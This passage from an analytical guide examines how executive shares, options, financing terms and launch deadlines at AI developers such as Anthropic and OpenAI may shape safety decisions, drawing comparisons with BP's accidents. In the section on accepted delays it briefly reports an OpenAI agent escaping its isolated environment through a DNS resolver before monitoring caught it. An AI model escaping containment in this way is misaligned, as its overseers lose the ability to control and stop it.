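The analysis would measure how much the executive gains or loses when the company's value changes by 1 per cent. For shares and share units, this is 1 per cent of the share price times the number held. Options need an adjustment because an option's value changes by less than the share price does. The ratio of these two changes, called delta, is close to 1 when the share price is far above the exercise price and close to 0 when it is far below.

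Exposure to a 1% change = 0.01 × share price × (shares + share units + delta × options)

For example, in August *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (Weinberg and Pau, 2026) quoted a person close to the company who put Amodei's stake at roughly 2 per cent. Anthropic's funding round in May had valued it at $965 billion, according to Thairath Online. At that valuation, his stake would be worth about $19.3 billion, and a 1 per cent change in the company's value would change his wealth by about $193 million.

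The ownership table in Anthropic's October filing shows a smaller stake for Amodei. *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reproduces the table, which lists him as having 240,637,980 shares on 30 September, including some options and share units. Lichtenberg estimates that there would be 16.9 billion shares in total if everyone with a right to shares took them up, which would make Amodei's stake about 1.4 per cent.

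The reported 2 per cent was roughly right as a share of the stock that would exist after the listing. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes the November version of the filing, which lists 13.09 billion such shares. Amodei holds 1.8 per cent of those, or 1.5 per cent of the larger count that includes the options and share units in the filing. The error comes from multiplying a percentage of the smaller count by a valuation based on the larger one. Multiplying the number of shares he holds by the price is safer than using percentages.

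| Basis | Holding | Effect of a 1% change | Effect if he keeps only 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported 2% of $965 billion | $19.3 billion | $193 million | $38.6 million |
| Shares in the filing, at the May price of $58.90 | $14.2 billion | $142 million | $28 million |
| Shares left after the listing, at $85 | $20.2 billion | $202 million | $40 million |

The first estimate was 36 per cent too high for May. By late November it was about right, but only because the share price had risen. The figures in the table treat his options as shares, since the ownership table doesn't give their exercise prices. This hardly matters because options make up less than 1 per cent of the total.

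The last column reflects a promise by Anthropic's seven co-founders to give away 80 per cent of their shares. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, notes that the company's filing describes the pledge as voluntary and revocable. According to Lichtenberg, 4.6 million shares that Amodei once owned are already in donor-advised funds, accounts whose money can only go to charity.

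An analyst should report both columns, because it isn't obvious which one describes the incentive. If a founder means to keep the pledge and wants money for himself, he has only a fifth of the full exposure. If he cares as much about what the charities could do with the money, he has the full exposure, and he might even be more motivated to raise the share price, since buying malaria nets is a better reason to do so than buying a yacht.

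Suppose Anthropic offered him a hypothetical safety bonus of up to 20 per cent of his actual $1.4 million salary, or $280,000. He would gain as much from a rise of about an eighth of a cent in the share price, or six tenths of a cent if he keeps only a fifth of his shares. The bonus would be financially irrelevant to him, but it could still have an effect by showing everyone below him what the company counts as success. The same percentage could also matter a good deal to a manager with few shares, as BP's bonus formula seems to have done at Texas City.

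### Options, shares and the appetite for risk

Two executives with the same exposure can have opposite attitudes to a gamble. On the day its holder uses it, an option pays

max(share price − exercise price, 0)

so the holder takes part in every gain above the exercise price but loses nothing more once the price is below it.

Suppose a company's shares trade at $85. A cautious plan would take them to $90 for certain. A risky plan has an even chance of taking them to $125 or to $45, an average of $85. A shareholder does better on average with the cautious plan. Someone with an option at an exercise price of $85 gets $5 from the cautious plan. The risky plan gives them $40 half the time and nothing the other half, an average of $20. The option holder therefore gains four times as much on average from the plan that is worse for the company.

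Which plan an option holder prefers depends on the exercise price. With an exercise price of $5, the cautious plan pays $85 and the risky one averages $80, so this option holder would prefer the cautious plan, as the shareholders do. The analyst therefore needs to know the exercise prices, not just that the chief executive has options, and should be most concerned about options with an exercise price near or slightly above the shares' current value.

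Owning shares can discourage an executive from taking safety risks if the executive has to keep them. Suppose that skipping a test raises the share price by 5 per cent now but creates a 10 per cent chance that, within three years, an accident destroys 80 per cent of the company's value. An executive who sells next month gains 5 per cent. One who must hold for three years loses about 3.4 per cent on average (1.05 × 0.92 = 0.966). The restraint therefore depends on when the executive can sell and whether buyers learn of the danger before then.

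But even shareholders who never sell can lose no more than the value of their shares, however much harm the company does to other people. If a company worth $1.1 trillion, roughly Anthropic's value after listing, had a 1 per cent chance of causing a hypothetical $10 trillion accident, the expected cost would be $100 billion to the world but at most $11 billion to the owners. Spending $20 billion on a safeguard that removed the risk would therefore benefit the public but lose the shareholders money. Long holding periods address the problem of executives selling too early, but not harm that isn't reflected in the share price.

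### What is public about each company

#### Anthropic

The $18 million figure for Dario Amodei's pay comes from a draft prospectus seen by Reuters. *Anthropic IPO filing shows CEO Dario Amodei earned $18M last year* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that most of it was shares and options. Daniela Amodei, his sister and the company's president, received $16.4 million. In July 2026 the company doubled both their salaries to $1.4 million.

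A Chinese summary of *Fortune*'s analysis, 张's *Anthropic七位创始人近乎平分股权，IPO后持股价值或高达2000亿美元*, puts each sibling's 2025 salary at $654,167 and their shares and options at about $13 million. That leaves more than $4 million of Dario Amodei's total unexplained. The rest may be a routine expense, such as personal security. An analyst would check the pay table to find out.

The awards for 2026 are larger. According to 张, each sibling received about 1.4 million options and 2.4 million share units in February, and another 537,000 units in July. The units vest, meaning they become the holder's property, in quarterly portions after the listing and only while the holder remains at the company. At $85 per unit, each sibling's units are worth about $250 million. For most of 2026, both executives would receive that money only if Anthropic went public. This gave them an incentive tied to the listing date,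 so a decision made shortly before the listing deserves a closer look. The amount was still small compared with the shares they already had, which the listing also made easier to sell.

*Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly* (Gerut, 2026) describes Anthropic as paying all seven founders under a philosophy of internal pay parity. Unusually, a founder therefore can't earn a raise by making a product succeed or by running the safety work well. The press accounts of the filing describe salary, options and share units, but mention no measure of safety.

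Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO* that each founder sold about 3.38 million shares in the listing, for some $280 million. The Amodeis had also sold some shares in April, at $25.91 each. The founders can't sell more until about six months after the listing, and some of their shares stay locked for about a year. An analyst would put those dates on the timeline next to the release dates of new models.

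The directors who will oversee executive pay at Anthropic are also investors in the company. Vas Narasimhan, who chairs the pay committee, bought about $10 million of shares with his wife, through a company they own, within weeks of joining the board. Yasmin Razavi is a partner at Spark Capital, whose funds have invested $777 million in Anthropic. If anyone proposed paying executives for safety at some cost to the share price, these directors would share the loss. Neither investment is improper, and investors often make attentive directors.

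#### OpenAI

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, owns no direct shares in the company. He told *Vanity Fair* in September 2026 that he has only a "tiny, tiny sliver of exposure" through an old investment in Y Combinator, the start-up investor he once ran. *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price* (Dina, 2026) reports that he now regrets turning down shares, because people distrust a motive they can't see. OpenAI's nonprofit parent reported paying him $76,001 for 2023.

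The exposure formula gives a figure near zero for Altman, so an analyst has to look for incentives elsewhere, in control, standing and his outside investments. Asked whether he does the job for power, Altman said that this "would be closer to true" and spoke of having the most interesting and influential job in the world. When OpenAI agreed in May 2024 to license posts from Reddit, it disclosed in its announcement that Altman was a Reddit shareholder and said that another executive had led the deal.

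#### SpaceX, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft

Elon Musk's awards at SpaceX, the rocket company that now also develops AI models, are at the other extreme. In the months before the company's June 2026 listing, he received 1.3 billion restricted shares in two awards, according to 张. Both depend on SpaceX reaching set market values, and one also depends on settling Mars and the other on data centres in space. If he met every target, the awards could be worth $650–700 billion.

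An award that pays nothing below a threshold behaves like an option. An executive just short of the threshold has a lot to gain from a gamble, and one who has fallen far below it has little of the award left to lose. None of the reported targets concerns safety, although the award agreements may contain conditions that a press summary leaves out. Musk's existing shares give him a reason to avoid gambles because he would lose money if their value fell, so an analyst would have to calculate the combined effect of the award and the shares.

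At Alphabet, Google's parent company, the chief executive's pay varies greatly depending on which figure is used. Sundar Pichai received $10.9 million for 2025, mostly for personal security, which put him behind Amodei. Stanciuc puts his pay at $213.9 million under another official measure, which counts changes in the value of shares he had not yet fully earned. Both figures are valid. The first reflects what the company awarded that year, and the second comes closer to what he gained from a rising share price.

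Part of the large award Pichai received in 2022 depended on how Alphabet's shares performed against those of other big US companies. Under a relative target like this, an AI accident that lowered the share prices of all large technology companies together would reduce the value of the shares but might barely affect whether the performance condition was met.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, takes a salary of $1 and no new share awards. Weinberg and Pau put his stake at less than 15 per cent. For every trillion dollars of Meta's value, a 1 per cent move in the share price changes the value of his stake by up to $1.5 billion, an amount no ordinary safety bonus could match.

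Microsoft is the clearest case of a large AI company linking executive pay to security. In 2023 hackers working for China read US officials' email through Microsoft's systems, and a federal review board blamed the company's security culture. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told Congress in June 2024 that one third of the individual-performance part of each senior leader's bonus would depend on cybersecurity. Security would therefore decide less than a third of the whole bonus. If individual performance made up 30 per cent of a bonus, for example, security would decide 10 per cent, the same weight that BP gave safety at Texas City.

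Satya Nadella, the chief executive, also asked for a smaller cash bonus for the year to June 2024 because of the security failures. He received $5.2 million instead of about $10.7 million, but his total pay still rose by 63 per cent, to $79.1 million, because most of it came in shares. The cut was a substantial sum but, as with the invented bonus, it was small relative to his total pay. A board that wanted security to weigh heavily would have to tie it to the share awards.

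### Would the money change a decision?

A large holding doesn't by itself push an executive towards risk. Suppose a delay would cost the company 1 per cent of its value but reduce the chance of an accident that would destroy 80 per cent of it. At Amodei's holding, the delay would cost him about $202 million and the accident about $16 billion. If he cared only about money, he should accept the delay whenever it lowered the chance of the accident by more than 1.25 percentage points (1 ÷ 80). The threshold would be the same for someone with a hundredth of his shares, or for him after an 80 per cent pledge, because the size of the holding cancels out.

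The size of a holding therefore shows how strongly money might influence a decision, but not in which direction. The direction depends on whatever makes gains and losses count differently for the executive: options near their exercise price, an early sale date, a milestone, or harm that falls on outsiders. Two executives with identical contracts could also decide differently because they disagree about the risk. One who thinks the accident has a one in a thousand chance will refuse the delay, while one who thinks the chance is one in twenty will accept it if it removes most of the danger.

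Founders may also want something other than money. Courtney Yu of the pay data company Equilar told Reuters that founders can live off the shares they already own. A founder who has taken $280 million in cash from the listing no longer depends on the share price for their way of life. But whether the company can afford its next model, and whether the founder wins, may still depend on it. The desire to fund that model or to win could favour caution or haste, and would not appear in a pay table.

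Statements about motive are weak evidence because people give up nothing by making them. Altman said that OpenAI is willing to grow revenue more slowly than it could, and that if the share price falls after a listing, "then it falls". *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) reports that Anthropic asks job candidates what they would do if its stock fell to zero, but candidates can probably guess which answer the company wants. A better test is to list the occasions when mission and money conflicted, what the executive did each time, and what was lost as a result.

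The best-known evidence from another industry gives little reason to expect that better-designed pay will make companies safe. *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (Fahlenbrach and Stulz, 2011) compared the pay and holdings of American bank chiefs before the crisis with how their banks performed during it. It found no evidence that banks did better when their chiefs had more at stake alongside shareholders, as would be expected if badly designed pay had caused the losses, and some evidence that those banks did worse. Banks that paid their chiefs more in options, or a larger part of their pay in cash bonuses, did not do worse than others. The chiefs had not sold their shares before the crash, and they lost very large sums.

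Many of them probably didn't see the danger. Bartlit similarly said of Macondo that nobody thought they were taking a risk. Pay that makes people care about a loss doesn't make them expect it.

*The Wages of Failure* (Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann, 2010) argues against taking too much comfort from the chiefs' losses. It found that between 2000 and 2008, top executives collected about $1.4 billion from bonuses and share sales at Bear Stearns and about $1 billion at Lehman Brothers. Both teams lost heavily when their banks collapsed but still made large net gains over the period. An executive who has already taken out that much money may be less afraid of a crash than their remaining shares suggest, which is why the records to collect include past sales.

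It is uncertain how far this evidence applies to AI. The bank study measured whether chief executives' interests matched those of shareholders, but a bank's shareholders may have wanted the risk, since creditors and taxpayers bore part of the loss. An AI developer's shareholders could be in the same position. If so, the study is a reason to be wary of giving executives more shares, but it is little guide to pay that depends directly on the condition of safeguards. BP's experience with process safety action items is more relevant to that kind of pay, though the evidence is thin.

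Dates are more useful than totals in an accident analysis. Amodei's 237 million shares are a constant incentive, so they explain little about any one decision. A vesting date, the end of a sale restriction or a condition that lapses at a listing can explain more. For example, an investigator would have a lead if a manager had approved a risky test a week before a large award that depended on it.

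### Shares as a reason to stay silent

Employees with shares can also lose money by speaking up, because revealing a danger may lower the share price and reduce the value of their own and their colleagues' shares. *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth* (Fore, 2026) put the average Anthropic employee's holding at more than $40 million, with at least 400 early hires at $100 million or more. A few large early holdings probably raise that average, but someone with $40 million in shares would still lose $2 million if the price fell 5 per cent.

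A company that controls whether people keep their shares can threaten them more directly. OpenAI did so until 2024. That May, Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that the company had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and not to reveal that they had made the promise. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, left without signing. He said the shares he expected to give up were at least 85 per cent of his family's net worth.

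Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares, that he had not known about the clause and that he was embarrassed by it. Piper then published company documents with Altman's signature that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested shares. Busy executives sign papers they haven't read, so his signature doesn't settle what he knew. But the power could have kept people quiet even if OpenAI never used it.

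OpenAI dropped the clause within days, released most former employees from their promises not to criticize it, and told them they would keep their shares. In June 2024 it also agreed to treat former and current staff alike when it arranged share sales. Because OpenAI was a private company, an employee excluded from those sales could hold valuable shares for years without being able to turn them into cash. Anthropic had also used non-criticism clauses in some severance agreements. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, said in July 2024 that the company was removing them and would not enforce the old ones against people who raised safety concerns.

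California has since made part of this a legal duty. SB 53, a state law in force since January 2026, bars large AI developers from punishing or silencing employees responsible for managing major safety risks who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities. An employee who owns shares could still lose money if the report lowers the share price.

A public listing makes staff less dependent on the company for chances to sell their shares. Dina (2026), in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*, reported that Anthropic's staff could sell 10 per cent of their shares on the first day of trading. For someone with $40 million in shares, that is $4 million before tax, enough to resign and speak without worrying about living costs, though the other 90 per cent was still a reason to wait. OpenAI's staff still depend more on the company for chances to sell because they have no public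 market yet, and Altman has ruled out a listing in 2026.

To find out whether employees stay quiet to protect their shares, an analyst would collect every version of the exit agreement, the rules for share sales, and a list of people whom the company barred from selling or whose shares it cancelled, with the reasons. Confidential interviews with former employees would help, particularly with those who gave up money. Counts of internal safety complaints could also help if the analyst compares the same employees before and after they can sell their shares. Comparing richer employees with poorer ones would be misleading, because the richer ones mostly joined early and may differ in loyalty, seniority and access to information.

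## How to examine revenue targets, financing terms and release deadlines

An executive's shares are a constant incentive, but a launch date creates pressure in particular weeks, often while staff are testing the model for dangerous abilities. In the final days at Macondo, BP's team kept revising its plan for leaving the well and never formally analysed it. An analyst can check whether an AI developer hurried a release in a similar way by reconstructing the schedule and then looking for what kept the launch date from being moved.

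### Reconstructing a release

The analyst starts with the earliest approved plan and records the scheduled dates for the end of training, the period of safety testing, the sign-off (the decision that the model may be released) and the launch. Later versions are less useful because companies revise their schedules as they go, and everything looks on time in the last revision. For every change, the analyst records the old and new dates, who made the change and when, and the reason that person wrote down. A reason written after an incident is much weaker evidence than one written before it.

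In this invented example, a company plans 30 days of testing, training ends 18 days late, and the launch date holds.

| Step | First plan | What happened | Recorded change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training ends | 1 March | 19 March | Head of training, 26 February: "hardware faults" |
| Safety testing | 2–31 March (30 days) | 20–31 March (12 days) | None |
| Sign-off | 1 April | 1 April | None |
| Launch | 3 April | 3 April | None |

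Days left for testing = days planned − days training ran late + days the launch moved

That gives 30 − 18 + 0 = 12 days of testing, or 40 per cent of the plan. Nobody recorded a decision to cut testing, and perhaps nobody saw it as a decision. Testing shrank because whoever controlled the launch date did not move it. If that person knew training was late, the analyst should treat keeping the date as a decision and ask what launching on 21 April would have cost.

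One shortened test may have a good explanation, so the analyst can compare several releases and calculate how much of each delay was taken from testing time. In the example, testing lost all 18 days. If the company had postponed the launch by six days, testing would have lost 12 days, or two thirds of the delay. If nearly every delay shortens testing instead of postponing the launch, the launch date is fixed in practice and testing gets whatever time remains.

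A shorter testing period doesn't necessarily mean less testing, though. With two and a half times as many testers, the company could fit the planned hours into 12 days. It could also automate some tests or run them on earlier versions of the model while training continued. The analyst should therefore compare the list of planned tests with the list of completed ones. But extra staff can't speed up all testing, since an outside expert looking for weaknesses needs time to learn how a model behaves.

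A full 30 days would also be of little use if the company did not intend to act on the results. The timeline should include what the testers found, when they reported it, and whether the launch date could still change. For example, Bloomberg Businessweek described a message that Dario Amodei received in February 2025, days before the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Senior safety staff were worried that, without the right safeguards, the model could help someone create bioweapons. Competitors were rushing out their own models at the time. An analyst would want that message, Amodei's reply and every later change to the model or the release date.

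### Shortened testing at OpenAI in 2024 and 2025

OpenAI's staff have described a case similar to the invented example. In July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that safety staff had felt pressed to rush GPT-4o's tests to meet a May launch date, and that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. "We basically failed at the process," one person told the paper. A member of the team responsible for the tests said that a single week had been enough to complete them, but admitted that the timing was squeezed. OpenAI said that the launch had been stressful for its staff but that it had not cut corners.

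OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May, the day before Google's annual developer conference. The *Wall Street Journal* later reported that executives had wanted to launch ahead of Google. A planning document that gave this as the reason for the date would be much better evidence than the timing alone.

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to examine new models, down from months. Some testers had less than a week with the model o3. A tester of the older GPT-4 said that some dangerous abilities were found only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. Both accounts could be true, because automated tests quickly check for known problems and the GPT-4 tester was talking about unknown ones.

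Days after that report, OpenAI published a new version of its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for severe risks. It sets conditions for a release but no minimum number of days for testing. A model that reaches "High" capability must have adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" capability must also have them during development. Staff write up the evidence, and an internal safety group reviews it before the company's leaders decide. A 12-day test could satisfy these rules if it covered what they require, so an analyst can't show a breach from the length of the test alone. OpenAI can amend the framework, so the analyst needs the version in force on the day of the release.

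Altman later described a stricter standard in Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). He said OpenAI should neither train nor release a model without a credible safety case, meaning an evidence-backed argument that people can control and monitor the model and that it does what they intend. He said safety has to determine the pace, whatever the business pressure. To test whether OpenAI follows this standard, an analyst would look for a launch it postponed because the safety case wasn't ready.

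### Commitments that can fix a date

A launch date is harder to move when people outside the company are counting on it or on the revenue expected from the launch. Anthropic's stock-market filing is unusually useful for examining these pressures because it includes many of the relevant contracts.

#### Revenue targets

In April 2026 Google, which sells competing models, agreed to invest $10 billion in Anthropic. Bloomberg's *Google Plans to Invest Up to $40 Billion in Anthropic* (2026) reported that Google would invest another $30 billion if Anthropic met performance targets. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) also gives $30 billion as the amount Google can tie to revenue targets.

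*Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) gives a lower figure from the same filing, up to $20 billion. According to Zinner, Anthropic can request the money until December 2030, subject to its revenue over the preceding 12 months and to conditions in certain compute contracts. Google can postpone the part tied to revenue. Anthropic had drawn none of the money by 30 June. An analyst would need to check the agreement itself to resolve the difference between the two figures.

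Such a target puts more pressure on a launch when the company is close to missing it. Suppose a company has revenue of $60 billion over 12 months, and a new model would add $500 million a month. Launching six weeks late costs it $750 million, or 1.25 per cent of the year's revenue. The delay causes the company to miss its target only if it would otherwise have beaten the target by less than $750 million.

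Anthropic told investors that it has historically exceeded Google's targets, which suggests that no single launch was decisive. Outsiders can't check the margin because the company blacked out the targets in the published exhibits, as Rijo notes. The money also mattered less to Anthropic than its size suggests, since the company had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before it listed.

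Other financing has little to do with launch dates. Amazon will provide up to $15 billion more as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity. The chip company Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion of notes in place of rent for equipment, which eases the pressure for cash now but increases it later. The notes carry 9 per cent interest, which Anthropic adds to the debt every quarter, so a billion dollars left unpaid for three years would grow to about $1.31 billion.

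#### Compute commitments

The largest commitments are for computing power, and press reports give several totals that count different things. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) gives $417 billion. The other totals appear in the titles of *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) and *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026).

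| Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|
| $276.2 billion | Minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft, whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity |
| $321.4 billion | Leases that Anthropic had signed by 30 June but that had not started |
| $417 billion | Future leases of computing power and infrastructure, from the October filing |
| $900.9 billion | All purchase and lease obligations in the November version, mostly for computing |
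| $70.7 billion | The part of the $900.9 billion due in the year after 30 September |

The amounts overlap, so adding them up would count the same contracts twice.

The $70.7 billion works out at about $194 million a day, more than 360 times the daily lease of the Deepwater Horizon. Delaying a new model costs Anthropic only the extra revenue the model would have brought in, not the day's rent, which is due either way and still pays for computers that can serve existing customers or run other research. BP wasted a day's rent with each lost day because it had leased the rig to work on one well at a time.

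The commitments create pressure less directly, because Anthropic has to find the money. In *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, Kahn (2026) quotes the company telling investors, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly." About 80 per cent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, and many customers can cut back or leave at short notice. They may do so within weeks if a rival's model is better, but Anthropic's obligations run for years.

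In late 2026, however, Anthropic could afford to wait. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion and its computing bill was $9.86 billion. Its existing cash and investments would cover nearly two years of payments at the coming year's rate. According to EconoTimes, Amodei said in December 2025 that the company chose commitments it could survive if growth was near the 10th percentile of what it expected. So these obligations are a poor explanation for cutting 18 days from a test, though they could explain why a company would refuse to go a year without selling new models. A developer with the same contracts but little cash might not be able to afford even a short delay.

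#### Listings and missed targets

A stock-market listing also creates a deadline. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) named Anthropic as one of three American companies that might list in 2026 at more than $1 trillion each, which no company had yet done on a US exchange. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* argued that the first AI company to list would reach the largest pool of investors, who would then judge its rivals against its price.

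Before the listing, executives may want an impressive new model to show investors, but they also have a strong reason to avoid a scandal. An analyst can compare the time spent on testing in those months with the time spent on earlier releases of similar models. The analyst can also examine internal targets. The Next Web mentions reports that OpenAI had missed some of its own targets for revenue and users, and its finance chief replied that demand was a "vertical wall". If a company misses a target and then brings a launch forward, it is worth asking for the minutes of the meetings in between.

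### Delays that the companies accepted

An analyst who collects only shortened tests will conclude that deadlines always win. In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic chose to wait.

OpenAI paused training of its most capable models twice. The newsletter post *AI* (Parekh, 2026) summarises press reports that the first pause lasted two weeks in late July, after the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI announced the second on 26 September, to last until it had better safeguards. Six days earlier, an agent had escaped its isolated environment through a DNS resolver, a service that looks up internet addresses. Monitoring software flagged the escape within 15 minutes, but staff took another two and a half hours to stop the training by hand. If OpenAI's 30-minute rule for severe alerts, announced in August, covered this alert, staff exceeded the limit by about two hours.

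The pauses show that OpenAI can stop valuable work. They are weaker evidence of whether it would do so before anything had gone wrong, because continuing after an escape would also hurt the company. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September, between the two pauses. An analyst would need the schedule from before July to learn whether the first pause delayed that launch.

Anthropic's delays are stronger evidence because, by its own account, no incident prompted them. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced several decisions in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which news reports partly conflated. Anthropic delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the protection of its weights, the learned numbers someone would have to steal to copy the model. Separately,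 it had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous requests, improved. It had also limited the use of one model inside the company.

CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei calling the release pause and the internal limits "costly delays", but its opening treats the six weeks as a delay to a release. A reconstruction needs to list each decision separately because each has a different cost. Starting pretraining later affects revenue only when the finished model reaches customers later than planned, while holding back a finished model loses sales immediately. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) points out that Anthropic's existing models stayed on sale during the delay.

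The size of the sacrifice is open to dispute. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, six weeks would be nearly half of it.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled how long the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities. The median estimate in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) is two to three days, which the group thinks is slightly too low. The estimate is small partly because Anthropic's other research continues. The group expected more from another of Amodei's measures, a trial rule that Anthropic wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop the next. If kept up throughout a period of rapid AI-driven progress,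 the rule would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

If the delay sets research back by only two or three days, Anthropic probably loses little of its technical lead, so the delay is a weaker sign that it put safety ahead of winning. Anthropic could still lose revenue, because customers pay for finished models, not research.

*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose about 7 per cent when the market opened after it announced the delay. A rise of that size adds roughly $1.4 billion to a holding like Amodei's. The delay may not have caused the rise, since newly listed shares swing widely and rumours of a code-breaking breakthrough at Anthropic had circulated all weekend. Still, an analyst can't assume that a delay hurts executives financially just because they call it costly.

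Delaying a release may also bring other rewards. Anthropic was under heavy criticism from AI safety researchers, and more than 100 protesters had gathered outside its headquarters on the day it listed. Amodei writes that many recruits chose the company for its responsible practices. A company that cared only about money might therefore accept some delays, and observers would struggle to tell it apart from one that cared about safety. The two would differ in whether they accepted a costly delay that nobody outside the company would hear about.

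Another possibility, raised by a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, is that Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and had other uses for its computers anyway. The training plan from before the decision would show whether this is right. A record of whether the hardware was ready in November would also show this, because, according to Zinner, Anthropic did not expect the last of the capacity it rents from SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI business, until December. None of this is evidence that the delay was fake.

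The date of the decision matters too. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that the listing took place on 19 November, 11 days before the announcement, but Amodei wrote only that the company had decided "recently". If it decided before the listing, it accepted the delay while it still had shares to sell, which would be better evidence of its priorities than a decision made afterwards.

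Even on a sceptical reading, Anthropic's leaders moved a date though no accident or government order forced them to. That counts against any claim that commercial pressure makes every deadline immovable. It doesn't show what they would do if they had to wait six months, or what they did before earlier releases. Amodei has said the company may wait longer if it isn't satisfied in January, so any conditions it wrote down in November will be useful evidence.

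### Whether competition sets the pace

Executives may object that they can't set their own pace. If one company tests for 30 days and its rival for 12, the rival launches first, wins the customers and can afford a better model next time. A new chief executive would face the same market and make the same decision, so an analysis that examined only the executive would miss the competitive pressure behind the decision. Amodei calls the race to the bottom driven by competition "very real".

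Anthropic has put a version of this argument to investors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the filing to mean that the company will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in "closing the loop", which means using AI models to build better ones. He also infers that Anthropic would not slow down unilaterally. About a month later, it unilaterally delayed pretraining by six weeks. Its leaders may have changed their minds or thought six weeks was too short to count as slowing down.

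The argument doesn't depend on greed. Roger Dearnaley, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, imagined an executive who thinks AI has an 80 per cent chance of going well if their own company develops it quickly, and 60 per cent if someone else does. That executive would expect stopping alone to make things worse, and might carry on even if they owned no shares. This complicates the test of what a competent person with nothing at stake would have decided, because the decision to hurry may come from a belief about rivals rather than from pay.

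But those percentages are invented, and most executives think their own company is the careful one. The calculation also compares racing with stopping, whereas most decisions in a release schedule are much smaller. Anthropic gave up six weeks in the same market, so it is hard to argue that competition rules out another 18 days of testing. A company that is behind or short of money may be less able to wait.

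Companies' decisions also create some of the competitive pressure that is used to explain them. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic, by racing, induces others to race. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework explicitly allows a rival's conduct to affect OpenAI's own safeguards. If a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its requirements, provided that it says so publicly and judges that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm.

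Competition should be included among the causes acting on the executive, but it needs evidence. The analyst would check whether the launch date moved after a rival's announcement, whether anyone mentioned the rival in writing at the time, and whether companies facing the same rivals kept their full testing periods. If they did, competition explains why the industry was in a hurry but not why this company cut this test. The manager of another BP refinery, for example, refused to make the full cuts even though he sold into much the same oil market.

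Company law gives Anthropic's leaders some discretion as well. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes it as a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people affected by the company's conduct and with its stated public purpose. The directors couldn't plausibly claim the law obliged them to launch as early as possible.

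If competition is the main cause, the remedy has to cover several companies at once. Employees of frontier AI developers addressed this in a July 2026 open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Amodei now proposes a law that would make every developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. No developer would fall behind a domestic rival by obeying it. Lifland estimates that such a rule would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and argues for a longer wait and an international agreement.

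A private agreement among the companies would be legally risky. The Associated Press reported that people who pay for chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026, alleging that the companies' leaders had entered into an illegal agreement between competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust exemption so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

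The suit makes it more believable that executives who wanted to slow down together held back because of legal advice. It is a poor excuse for a shortened test, since a company can give its own testers more time without a rival's agreement. If the companies have to hand over documents, the case may also reveal schedules and messages that outsiders have never seen, although being sued gives executives a good reason to write less down.

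## How to measure the compute, staff and budget given to safety

Extra weeks of testing help little if the testers can't get computers to run the tests. At an AI developer, almost every large experiment needs compute, the processing power of specialised chips. Safety researchers compete for it with the people who train new models and with paying customers. An analyst would therefore measure compute first, then staff and money.

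### Why compute is the scarce resource

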